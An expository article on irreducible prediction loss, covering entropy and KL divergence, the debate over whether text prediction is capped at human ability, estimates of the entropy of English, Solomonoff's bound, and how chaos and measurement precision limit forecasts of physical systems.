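# Irreducible loss from chaos and measurement noise in predicting physical data

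## Prediction loss, entropy and the loss no model can remove

Irreducible loss is the prediction error that remains for the best possible predictor, given a fixed set of inputs. It is above zero whenever the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, someone who knows the exact bias of a coin still cannot predict the next toss with certainty. The idea comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) notes that climate scientists now use the same tools to assess the limits of forecast skill. Machine-learning researchers use them to judge how much a model could still improve.

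Developers train large AI models mostly by having them predict data. Some people argue that a model that learns to predict text will end up near the ability of the humans who wrote it. Video, sensor streams and scientific measurements have no human author, so any limit on predicting them must have another source. Identifying that source requires an exact way to score predictions.

### Scoring a thermometer forecast

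A probabilistic model that predicts a thermometer's reading one hour ahead, in whole degrees Celsius, assigns a probability to every possible reading. Its loss on that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reading that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, zero if it was 1, and infinite if it was 0. The average over many predictions is the log loss. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

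Now suppose that the readings follow some true distribution p. The entropy of the reading,

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)),

is the log loss of a predictor that outputs p itself. Kleeman's review *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* (2011), a survey of forecasting theory for turbulent systems, has a handy example: a place where past temperatures are roughly normal, with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Someone who knows only that history pays about 4.4 bits per whole-degree reading.

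Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the predictor has seen the inputs X. If the current reading narrows the spread for the next hour to about 1.6 °C, roughly 2.7 bits remain. This is 1.7 bits less than the unconditional entropy H(Y). That reduction is the mutual information between input and target, which is the most any predictor can gain from the current reading.

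The last quantity is the KL divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which measures the extra log loss that a predictor pays for using probabilities q when the true ones are p.

### The identity

For any single outcome, −log q = −log p + log(p/q). Averaging both sides over outcomes drawn from p gives

average log loss = H(Y) + D(p‖q).

The first term does not contain q, so no change to the model can affect it. The second is never negative. With its sign flipped, it is the average of log(q/p) under p. Because the logarithm is concave, that average is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is the sum of q, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The second term is zero only when q and p agree.

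The same derivation works for forecasts with inputs and a lead time. In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, Catt (2026) states that the expected log loss of a forecast h steps ahead equals the conditional entropy of the future value plus the expected KL divergence of the forecast from the true conditional distribution. The conditional entropy is the irreducible loss, or entropy floor, and the KL term is the reducible loss. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the identity is textbook material, and Catt credits its use in climate prediction to DelSole (2004).

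For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.88 bits per toss.

- A model that gives heads 50% pays exactly 1 bit: the floor of 0.88 plus a KL divergence of 0.12.
- A model that gives heads 90% pays 1.10 bits, of which 0.22 is KL divergence. It has the direction of the bias right and still does worse than the model that ignores the bias, because tails costs it 3.3 bits every time.
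- A model that gives heads 70% pays 0.88 bits, and a million more tosses of training data will not get it lower.

We know p in the coin example, but nobody knows it for real data. A measured loss is the sum of the two parts, and we cannot tell from the loss alone how large each part is. Kleeman observes that the public often blames meteorologists for errors that come from uncertain starting conditions, and that meteorologists are "not always averse to using the reverse strategy".

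### The floor belongs to a task

The floor of 0.88 bits applies to this coin and a predictor that sees nothing of the toss. A tossed coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so a predictor that measured its speed and spin accurately enough as it left the thumb could easily do better than 0.88 bits. In general, a floor depends on the target, the resolution, the inputs and the lead time, and it has no definite meaning unless all four are stated.

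Entropy depends on the prediction target. Whether the next reading will be above freezing is a yes-or-no question, so its entropy can't exceed 1 bit. The entropy of the reading itself can be several bits.

The minimum loss depends on how finely the data are recorded. US weather stations measure temperature to a tenth of a degree, but the main body of their reports gives it in whole degrees, under the rules in Federal Meteorological Handbook No.1's *Temperature and Dew Point* (2005). Predicting tenths instead of whole degrees splits each degree into ten nearly equally likely values, which adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the loss. The minimum loss for a one-hour forecast rises from 2.7 bits to 6.0. The forecast is no less skillful, because the loss of a forecast that ignores the current reading also rises by 3.3 bits, from 4.4 to 7.7, and the gap between them stays at 1.7 bits.

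The floor for images also depends on resolution. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated it for web photographs shrunk to 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side. The estimate per image rose with resolution, from 602 nats to 2,026 and then 6,806. The estimate per predicted colour value fell from about 3.1 nats to 2.2, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a finer image resemble each other more.

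Adding an input can lower the floor but never raise it, and the reverse holds for discarding or summarising inputs. Catt derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. If a model is given only the last few readings, the floor rises by exactly the information that the older readings would have added about the target, given the recent ones. Catt concludes that a bigger or cleverer model can shrink only the KL term, so anyone who has reached the floor needs better inputs. He calls this "complexity futility".

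**Lead time.** A first-order autoregressive process shows how the minimum loss rises with lead time. In this model, each hour's departure from the mean temperature equals φ times the previous hour's departure plus fresh random noise, with φ = 0.95. The influence of the current reading shrinks by a factor of 0.95 every hour while the noise accumulates. After h hours, the variance of the best forecast is the long-run variance times (1 − φ^(2h)), and the information that the current reading still carries is −½ log(1 − φ^(2h)). Applying these formulas to Kleeman's 5 °C station gives the following.

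| Lead time | Spread of best forecast (°C) | Floor, whole degrees (bits) | Floor, tenths (bits) | Information from current reading (bits) | Variance of best forecast (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.56 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| 6 hours | 3.39 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 0.56 | 11.5 |
| 24 hours | 4.78 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 0.06 | 22.9 |
| Long run | 5.00 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0 | 25 |

(Catt uses φ = 0.95 too, and writes that the information stays above half a nat through step 10. His own formula puts the crossing between steps 4 and 5.)

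The bottom row is the entropy of the long-run distribution, which climate scientists call climatology. Once the irreducible loss reaches this value, the inputs no longer improve the forecast, and the best forecast is the historical record. For day-to-day weather this happens at a lead time of a few weeks (Schneider and Griffies, 1999, *A Conceptual Framework for Predictability Studies*). Kleeman estimates that the ocean takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as the atmosphere to settle into its long-run statistics, so its irreducible loss rises far more slowly.

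The floor need not rise steadily with lead time if the predictor has only part of the record. In a second example, Catt simulates a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle and gives the forecaster only the latest value. That value carries 0.14 nats of information about the next month, almost none about the value six months ahead (0.0004 nats), and 0.49 nats about the same month next year. Similarly, an outdoor temperature reading at noon is a better guide to tomorrow noon than to midnight. The floor dips because the input is truncated. If the statistics of the process don't change over time and the predictor has the entire past, forecasting one step further ahead is equivalent to forecasting the same value without the most recent reading, and removing an input can't lower the floor. With the full past and a lead of one step, the floor equals the entropy rate, the new uncertainty that each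 observation brings (Catt, 2026, *On the Limits of Prediction*).

All of these are averages over many forecasts, and the values for single forecasts can be quite different. Kleeman imagines a forecast of 30 °C for next week, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, at the station whose historical mean is 20 °C with the same standard deviation. The forecast is as uncertain as the historical record, so the reduction in entropy is zero, but it is still useful, and its KL divergence from the historical distribution is 2.0 nats. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), a study of El Niño, scores forecasts by a rescaled KL divergence, which is zero when the forecast matches climatology. Entropy reduction and KL divergence can differ for individual forecasts, but Kleeman shows that both average to the mutual information over a representative set.

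### Continuous quantities

For continuous quantities such as temperature, many models output a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. The log loss is then −log of the density at the observed value, and its lowest possible average is the differential entropy, h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The formula resembles that of ordinary entropy, but differential entropy behaves differently in two ways.

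The loss and its floor both depend on the units. For temperature, a density is probability per degree. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches the scale by 1.8, which spreads the same probability over more degrees and adds log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, to every model's loss and to the floor. Converting from Celsius to kelvin only shifts the scale, so it leaves both unchanged.

Differential entropy can also be negative. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is the base-2 logarithm of about 4.13σ, which is below zero when σ is under 0.24. If the inputs determine a temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the floor is −1.3 bits, but expressing the temperature in thousandths of a degree raises it to +8.7 bits. Zero therefore has no special meaning for a density loss, and a statement such as "the model has removed 90% of its loss" is not meaningful.

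Kleeman relates discrete entropy to differential entropy, h. If we round a continuous quantity into bins of width Δ, the entropy of the rounded value is approximately h − log Δ. This entropy grows without limit as the bins shrink, because writing a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. The instrument's reporting step normally sets Δ.

KL divergence D(p‖q) does not change when a value is re-encoded with an invertible function, such as taking the logarithm of a pressure. The re-encoding multiplies the true density p and the model's density q by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio p/q. Mutual information is also unchanged, because it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of input and target and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Reducible loss and information gained over climatology are therefore safer to compare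 across datasets than raw loss. This invariance does not extend to rounding, which is not invertible and can destroy information.

### Squared error

Weather models mostly train on squared or absolute error, and these have floors of their own. Let m be the mean of the target given the inputs, and f the model's forecast. Expanding the square gives

average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − f)²,

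because the cross term contains the average of Y − m, which is zero. The first term on the right is the conditional variance, and no forecast from those inputs can go below it. The second is what a better model could remove. For the station above, the floor is 2.4 °C² at one hour and approaches 25 °C². With absolute error the best forecast is the conditional median, and the floor is the average distance from it, about 1.25 °C at one hour.

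When everything is Gaussian, the variance floor and the entropy floor determine each other, because differential entropy is half the logarithm of 2πe times the variance. The mutual information is then −½ log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the inputs explain. Schneider and Griffies convert this into an index of predictive power. For one Gaussian variable, the index equals one minus the ratio of the forecast's root-mean-square error to that of the climatological mean. At the station, it is 0.69 for a one-hour forecast and 0.04 for a one-day forecast.

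Outside the Gaussian case, the squared-error floor can be a poor guide to the log loss floor. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to reach the station tomorrow, giving a reading of 15 °C, or to miss it, giving 25 °C. The conditional variance is 25 °C², the same as the station's long-run variance, so judged by squared error the forecaster has learned nothing. But the log loss floor has dropped from 4.4 bits to 1 bit. The forecast that minimises squared error is 20 °C, a reading the forecaster knows will not occur. A model at its squared-error floor may therefore miss much of what can be known about the distribution.

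### Scaling laws, and where the floor comes from

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. Henighan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and found that one form fit throughout:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is the model size or the training compute. The exponent α sets how expensive progress is. For images 8 pixels a side it was 0.19 for compute, so halving the reducible part takes about 40 times the compute. At 32 pixels it was 0.1, and halving takes about 1,000 times. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the KL divergence, on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. The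 image floors quoted earlier are constants of this type, which are estimates and can be wrong.

In physical data, three things keep the lowest achievable loss above zero. The first is chaos, which in a system like the atmosphere magnifies tiny errors in the starting point until they overwhelm the forecast. The second is instrument noise, which corrupts the inputs and, because the target is usually a reading too, adds random error to the target. The third is unobserved state, such as a front 200 km upwind when the forecaster's only input is one thermometer.

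## The human limit argued for text, and whether physical data has one

Chaos, noise and unobserved state are limits set by the world and the instruments that measure it. For text, some people propose a different kind of limit, the ability of its writers. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. A language model learns by matching its probabilities to human writing, so a perfectly trained one would reproduce the distribution of human writing.
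2. A model that reproduces that distribution writes what people would have written.
3. People's writing contains only the knowledge and reasoning that people already have.
4. So training on text never pushes a model towards abilities that its authors lack, and its ability levels off near theirs.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success), make a version of this argument. They accept that imitating humans can reproduce many human skills to a competent level, but write that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They rely mostly on step 3. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs are missing from existing text. They also imagine training an agent on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might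 have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. Experiments moved people from one way of thinking to the next, and Silver and Sutton think that a model without that contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

They also claim that high-quality text is running out. This is a separate problem, because a shortage of data would slow a model's progress no matter how skilled the writers of the text were.

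Silver and Sutton propose getting past the limit with data that people did not write. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. For the physical world, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements, such as a patient's resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels or the tensile strength of a new material. So even on their view, the limit applies to human data and human judgment, not to measurements. Silver is now working on such a system at Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the lab's investors, Huang and Lin describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation."

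The leading language models are trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about what text prediction could do alone. The argument for a human limit therefore has to be judged on its reasoning.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2023 that the argument confuses writing text with predicting it. He pointed out that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing a line picks two primes and multiplies them, but a model that processes text from left to right gets the product first and must factor it to predict the rest.

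Suppose an author picks two 300-digit primes at random and writes their product, followed by the primes themselves. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so each pick carries about 987 bits. Any predictor has a loss of nearly 2,000 bits on the product, because it depends on two random choices. The loss on the primes is then zero if the predictor can factor the product, and nearly 1,000 bits if it can't. No published method can factor such a 600-digit product in a practical amount of time, although the author needed only one multiplication to produce it.

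This example breaks step 2 as well as step 4. Given a new 600-digit product, a perfect text predictor will continue with the correct factors. No person could have worked them out from the product, and whoever wrote the list didn't have to.

Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples are a problem for step 3. A scientific paper's results section reports measurements that the authors didn't know until they ran the experiment, and a news story may report an event that nobody foresaw. Text therefore records outcomes in the world as well as its authors' thoughts, and a model gets a lower loss if it can predict either. Even the thoughts can be hard to predict, because a person may spend a day on a paragraph that the model must predict in a fixed number of computational steps per word.

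In the comments, one reader agreed that text prediction has no cap at human level but thought that Yudkowsky had inferred too much from this. The difficulty of a task for a predictor with unlimited resources tells us little about what a model with a fixed size and training budget will learn, just as the difficulty of predicting lottery numbers tells us almost nothing about the people who try. A model with limited capacity does best to use it where it reduces the loss most. Learning a writer's systematic mistakes might be worthwhile, but learning to predict random typos or factor 600-digit numbers probably is not. The reader added that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that perfectly predicting the signals from a retina is as hard, in the limit, as perfectly predicting the internet.

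Another reader saw no reason to think that current architectures could predict that well at any realistic size, and put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied to the first reader that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a model trained to imitate text can't surpass the people who wrote it.

The first reader and Yudkowsky agree that step 4 does not follow from the first three steps. The training objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has passed the human level. How far real models get is an empirical question, and they passed people early at prediction itself.

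### People against small language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The models are now old and very small, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a random passage, saw the right answer, and moved on to the next one. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and got between 26% and 32% right.

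Accuracy on the top guess isn't what language models train for, so the second experiment estimated people's log loss. This is awkward, because nobody can spread probabilities over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The researchers used comparisons instead:

- A player saw a passage and two candidate tokens. One was the true next token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters.
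- The player chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. This gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for the two tokens.
- If we add up the ratios of every token's probability to the true token's probability, we get one divided by the probability of the true token. The researchers estimated that sum from a sample of candidates. They divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 small gave the candidate, to correct for likelier candidates coming up more often.

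They collected 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages, and people came out with a higher loss than GPT-2 small.

An often-quoted figure had suggested that people predict text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity (the exponential of the log loss) of about 12 against GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the human figure, with good reason. They traced it to a study that asked people to rate how human some sentences looked, fitted a cubic curve to ratings of weak models, and extrapolated it a long way.

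The main objection to the experiments is that the game is unnatural, because people don't read in tokens and rarely have to put a number on the next word. Shlegeris and colleagues concede much of this. The gap in accuracy shrank considerably when they kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words. Some players found the scoring in the second experiment confusing, and poor calibration raises a player's loss, so part of the high human loss probably comes from stating probabilities badly. However, the method also makes losses look lower than they are, by up to half a bit in the researchers' tests, because each passage had only a few sampled candidates.

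The objection probably explains some of the gap between 29% and 56%, but probably not all of it. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier comparison on a podcast transcript, where 50 people together got 28% right and GPT-2 got 36%.

These small models predicted text better than people did, even though they wrote worse, so the writers' skill did not limit how well their text could be predicted. Writing a coherent sentence requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting someone else's sentence requires the odds of all the plausible ones. For web pages, that can take more general knowledge than any individual has. Whether better prediction brings other abilities is a separate question.

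### The entropy of English

The entropy of the text itself is a firmer limit, and Claude Shannon tried to measure it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) with a letter-guessing game. He used 27 symbols, the alphabet plus the space, which would take about 4.75 bits each if they were all equally likely. A subject who had seen the preceding text guessed the next letter until they got it right. With 100 letters of context from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

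Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the original text from those numbers, so the numbers carry the same information as the text. The entropy of the guess counts, ignoring any pattern in their order, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and it came to 1.3 bits per letter. The smallest entropy that could produce those guess frequencies gives a lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter. Strictly, the lower bound holds only if the subject guesses ideally, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it held anyway.

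Thomas Cover and Roger King later asked people to bet on letters instead of guessing them, and *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists their result alongside other early estimates. Today researchers can use a language model's log loss to estimate entropy. The log loss equals the entropy plus the model's KL divergence, so it is an upper bound on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measures it on short fiction, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports it for the Pile, a large mixed corpus.

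| Source | Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | People guess letters, given the last 100 | One biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | People bet on letters | English | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Log loss of Llama-3.3-70B | 925 stories from Reddit | About 0.9 to 1.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Log loss of Llama 3.1 405B | The Pile | 0.54 (per byte) |

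(Zhong and colleagues report 2.56 nats per token. The range in the table assumes three to four characters per token. A byte is about one character in English text.)

These numbers estimate different quantities. The Pile contains more than English prose, and it has been public for years, so a model may have seen some of the test text during training. The amount of context also differs from row to row, and context matters a great deal.

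*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the log loss per character of four models on web text as the context grew. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. At 100 characters the loss was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had thought that the entropy levels off at about that length, but the loss was still falling at 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline comes from the text and not from a quirk of one model. A long context may gradually reveal some hidden property of the document, such as its subject. If so, Scheibner and colleagues infer that the entropy left once a reader knows that property must be less than half a bit per character.

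The entropy of English has no settled value. The upper bound has dropped below half a bit for long web documents, and it could drop further with larger models and longer contexts. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured that the entropy per character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the length of the context, and therefore approaches zero. The total information in a text would then still grow with its length, but only as √N. The measured decline is much slower than 1/√N. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which reuses the same data, the curve doesn't match any known elementary function, which makes it hard to extrapolate.

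Most of the entropy of text, given its context, comes from the author's choices. Shannon noticed that his subject's errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the writer's thought could branch. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) similarly argue that language must have some entropy because a writer has "a certain amount of free will" in completing most passages. Context reduces this freedom. Several pages into a document, the names, the subject and much of the vocabulary are settled, and Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain. The freedom also varies by genre. Poems had a much higher loss than web pages or Wikipedia, while Zhong and colleagues found lower entropy in children's stories than in adult fiction.

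Some of the entropy in text comes from the events it describes rather than from the writer's choices. When a newspaper prints yesterday's maximum temperature, the number's entropy is that of the weather given everything earlier in the text.

Entropy also has little to do with skill. A toddler hitting a keyboard produces text with much higher entropy than a mathematician's proof. The proof could take great ability to predict well and still have an irreducible loss near zero. Similarly, when a text gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, the primes are hard to predict even though the product fully determines them.

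### A bound for any predictor

A third limit would apply to a predictor with unlimited computing power that starts out knowing nothing about its subject. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction in the 1960s, described such a predictor. It considers every computable hypothesis, meaning every program that outputs probabilities for the next observation given the earlier ones. Each hypothesis ν gets a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The predictor's probability for a sequence x is the weighted sum over all hypotheses:

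M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Hypotheses that predict well gain influence as data arrives, and hypotheses that predict badly lose it.

Let μ be the true distribution, and suppose that it is computable. It is then one of the hypotheses in the sum. The other terms can't be negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2.

Averaging over sequences drawn from μ turns the left side into the expected total log loss of the mixture and the first term on the right into the entropy of the sequence. The total expected excess loss is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is, so the average excess per prediction goes to zero as the sequence grows.

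For example, the coin from the previous section lands heads 70% of the time, so the entropy of a million tosses is about 881,000 bits. If the shortest program for the coin is 100 bits long, the mixture's total loss exceeds the entropy by at most 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per toss, because it has to learn how the coin behaves.

The mixture predictor still has a loss of about 881,000 bits because the short program for μ describes the probabilities of the tosses, not their outcomes. The mixture also includes programs that print particular sequences of a million tosses, and one of them prints the sequence that actually occurs. But that program has to contain the sequence, so it is almost always at least about 881,000 bits long, and its starting weight is too small to help. The predictor can identify it only by observing the tosses, and by then it has already incurred the loss on them. No predictor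 can have an average loss below the entropy of the tosses.

The bound has practical weaknesses. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and the value of K(μ) can shift by a constant depending on the programming language. For human text, K(μ) might be enormous, because a program for the true distribution would have to describe a great deal of human culture. The bound also ignores running time. Solomonoff's predictor would learn to factor the 600-digit products, but a real model would not, so limited computation adds to a real model's loss. That part of the loss is reducible in principle.

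Neither the entropy nor K(μ) is defined in terms of the authors' ability. Complicated authors may take longer to learn, but the extra learning is needed only once and doesn't set a level at which learning stops.

### A camera and a barometer

Of the three limits, only the authors' skill mostly disappears when the data come from an instrument. A barometer has no knowledge or reasoning for a model to copy, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument do not apply. Two kinds of data are partial exceptions. One is video of people talking, where the argument applies to the words they say, with the same weaknesses as before. The other is data that people have processed. Some weather archives, for example, fill the gaps between observations with the output of a physical model. A network trained on such an archive learns to reproduce that model's errors along with the weather, so it can score well against the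 archive while its forecasts of the actual weather are wrong. This is probably the closest that physical data comes to a human limit, and comparing the forecasts with raw observations would reveal the errors.

Solomonoff's bound applies unchanged to physical data, because its derivation requires only that the sequence's distribution be computable, a common assumption for rounded instrument readings. The extra loss incurred while learning the distribution might even be smaller than for text. The equations for the motion of air fit on a page, though a complete program would also have to describe the local terrain and the quirks of the instrument.

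Physical data also has entropy, but its source differs from that of text. For a barometer, the entropy is the uncertainty about the next reading that remains given the inputs, and no one chooses that reading as a writer chooses words. Readings from stations upwind would lower the entropy of the next hour's pressure, just as a writer's notes would lower that of the next chapter. How much the extra weather readings help depends on how precise they are and on how fast small errors in them grow.

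## How chaos limits prediction from an imperfect starting point

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, so its exact current state determines the next state, and the conditional entropy of the next state given the current one is zero. But any real instrument's record of the system has a positive entropy rate, meaning that past readings don't fully determine the next one. This is because specifying the exact state takes infinitely many digits, and an instrument records only the first few. Chaotic motion amplifies differences in the unrecorded digits until they are large enough to measure.

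### A deterministic rule that produces coin tosses

The logistic map is a one-line model of how a population changes from year to year:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t)),

with x between 0 and 1. At r = 4 it is chaotic, and a change of variable shows exactly why. Let x = sin²(πθ/2), where θ also lies between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(πθ/2) cos²(πθ/2) = sin²(πθ), the new θ is 2θ if the old one was below 1/2, and 2 − 2θ if it was above. In binary, each step deletes the first digit of θ after the point and, if that digit was a 1, flips all the others. So 0.1101… becomes 0.010….

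Suppose an instrument reports only whether x is above or below 1/2, which gives the first binary digit of θ. Over a long run the values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the binary digits of a typical starting value behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Each reading depends on one digit of the starting value that no earlier reading depended on, so the readings also behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The floor on the average loss is therefore 1 bit per reading, even for a model that has worked out the rule perfectly from a trillion earlier readings.

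A forecaster with a better instrument, who knows θ at the start to 33 binary digits (about ten decimal places), can forecast for about 33 steps, because the map uses up one digit per step. After that, the forecaster knows nothing about θ. *Predictability*, a review of forecasting limits in chaotic systems by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives the general rule for this kind of map: to know the state to k binary digits after t steps, one needs t + k digits at the start. If the target is θ in eight equal cells (three digits), the floor is zero for the first 30 steps, then 1 bit at step 31, 2 bits at step 32, and the full 3 bits from step 33 on. The thermometer's floor rose gradually from the first hour because new noise arrived every hour. No new noise arrives here, so the floor stays at zero until fewer than three of the starting digits are left.

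A forecast of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 binary digits at the start, or about 300 decimal places. No instrument comes anywhere near that.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

Most chaotic systems don't lose exactly one digit per step, and the Lyapunov exponent measures the rate in general. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart and are δ(t) apart after time t, the exponent λ is the long-run average of

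(1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀),

in the limit where δ₀ is infinitesimally small. When λ is positive, nearby states separate exponentially and the system is chaotic. For a map with one variable, λ is the average logarithm of the map's slope over the states it visits. The map for θ has a slope of 2 in size everywhere, so λ = ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit per step. The logistic map has the same exponent, although its slope varies a lot. An error at x = 0.05 grows by a factor of 3.6 in the next step, while an error at x = 0.45 shrinks to 0.4 of its size.

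As long as the error stays small, it grows as δ₀e^(λt). Setting this equal to the largest error the user will accept, Δ, and solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The accuracy of the measurement appears only inside a logarithm. The system's own instability, λ, divides everything.

Edward Lorenz's model of convection is the standard example. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the motion of a fluid layer heated from below to three equations:

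dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x is the strength of the overturning flow, and y and z describe the temperature pattern. The solution circles one of two steady states and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Each circuit takes about 0.7 time units. Boffetta and colleagues give λ = 0.90 per time unit for these settings.

The variable x ranges over roughly −20 to 20. With a tolerance of 1 and an initial error of 0.001, the prediction horizon is ln(1000)/0.9, or 7.7 time units, which is about 11 circuits. Each tenfold improvement in the instrument's accuracy adds ln(10)/0.9, or 2.6 time units. Doubling the horizon from 7.7 to 15.4 therefore requires an instrument a thousand times as accurate, and doubling it again requires a further millionfold improvement.

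These are averages, and individual forecasts vary around them. In a test on this system, Boffetta and colleagues found a mean horizon of 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of about 1.8. When they raised the constant 28 to 166.3, where long calm stretches alternate with violent bursts, the mean fell to 8.2 but the standard deviation rose to 4.4. Forecasts there would sometimes last much longer or shorter than the formula suggests.

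Lorenz also gave a general argument that doesn't require an exponent. A system whose variables stay within bounds must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If the system were stable, it would then closely follow its earlier path and keep repeating itself. So a system that never settles into repetition must be unstable, and states that differ imperceptibly will eventually diverge. He concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible "by any method" without exact knowledge of the present. For the atmosphere, he wrote, the sufficiently distant future could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries away.

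In the same paper, Lorenz plotted each peak of z against the next one and found that the points lay on a curve with a single sharp peak. He idealised the curve as a rule that doubles a number below 1/2 and otherwise subtracts its double from 2. This is the same map as the θ form of the logistic map at r = 4. An error in the height of one peak therefore roughly doubles by the next. This agrees with the Lyapunov exponent, since 0.9 nats per time unit over a circuit of 0.7 time units is about 0.9 bits, and one bit is a doubling.

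### Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, h_KS, helps link the Lyapunov exponent, which describes how errors grow, to the entropy floor, which concerns information. If we divide the possible states of a system into a finite number of cells and record at regular times which cell it occupies, the record has an entropy rate, measured here per unit of time. h_KS is the highest such rate (strictly, the supremum) over all possible divisions into cells.

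For the logistic map at r = 4, two cells are enough to give the maximum of 1 bit per step. With eight cells, the first reading takes 3 bits, but each later one adds only 1, because the earlier readings already determine its other two digits. In the thermometer example, reporting tenths instead of whole degrees added 3.3 bits to every reading. A finer scale adds that much every time if the signal contains fresh noise, but not if it is deterministic.

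For a system with one variable, Boffetta and colleagues explain why the entropy rate should equal λ by considering a long trajectory sent to a receiver who tolerates errors up to Δ.

1. Send the rule, once. Its length doesn't depend on how long the trajectory is.
2. Send the starting state with precision δ₀, and let the receiver compute forward.
3. When the receiver's error reaches Δ, send a correction that brings it back down to δ₀. This takes log₂(Δ/δ₀) bits.
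4. Repeat. Corrections come on average every (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀) time units.

Dividing the number of bits in a correction by the time between corrections gives λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. The precision δ₀ cancels because finer corrections take more bits but are needed proportionally less often.

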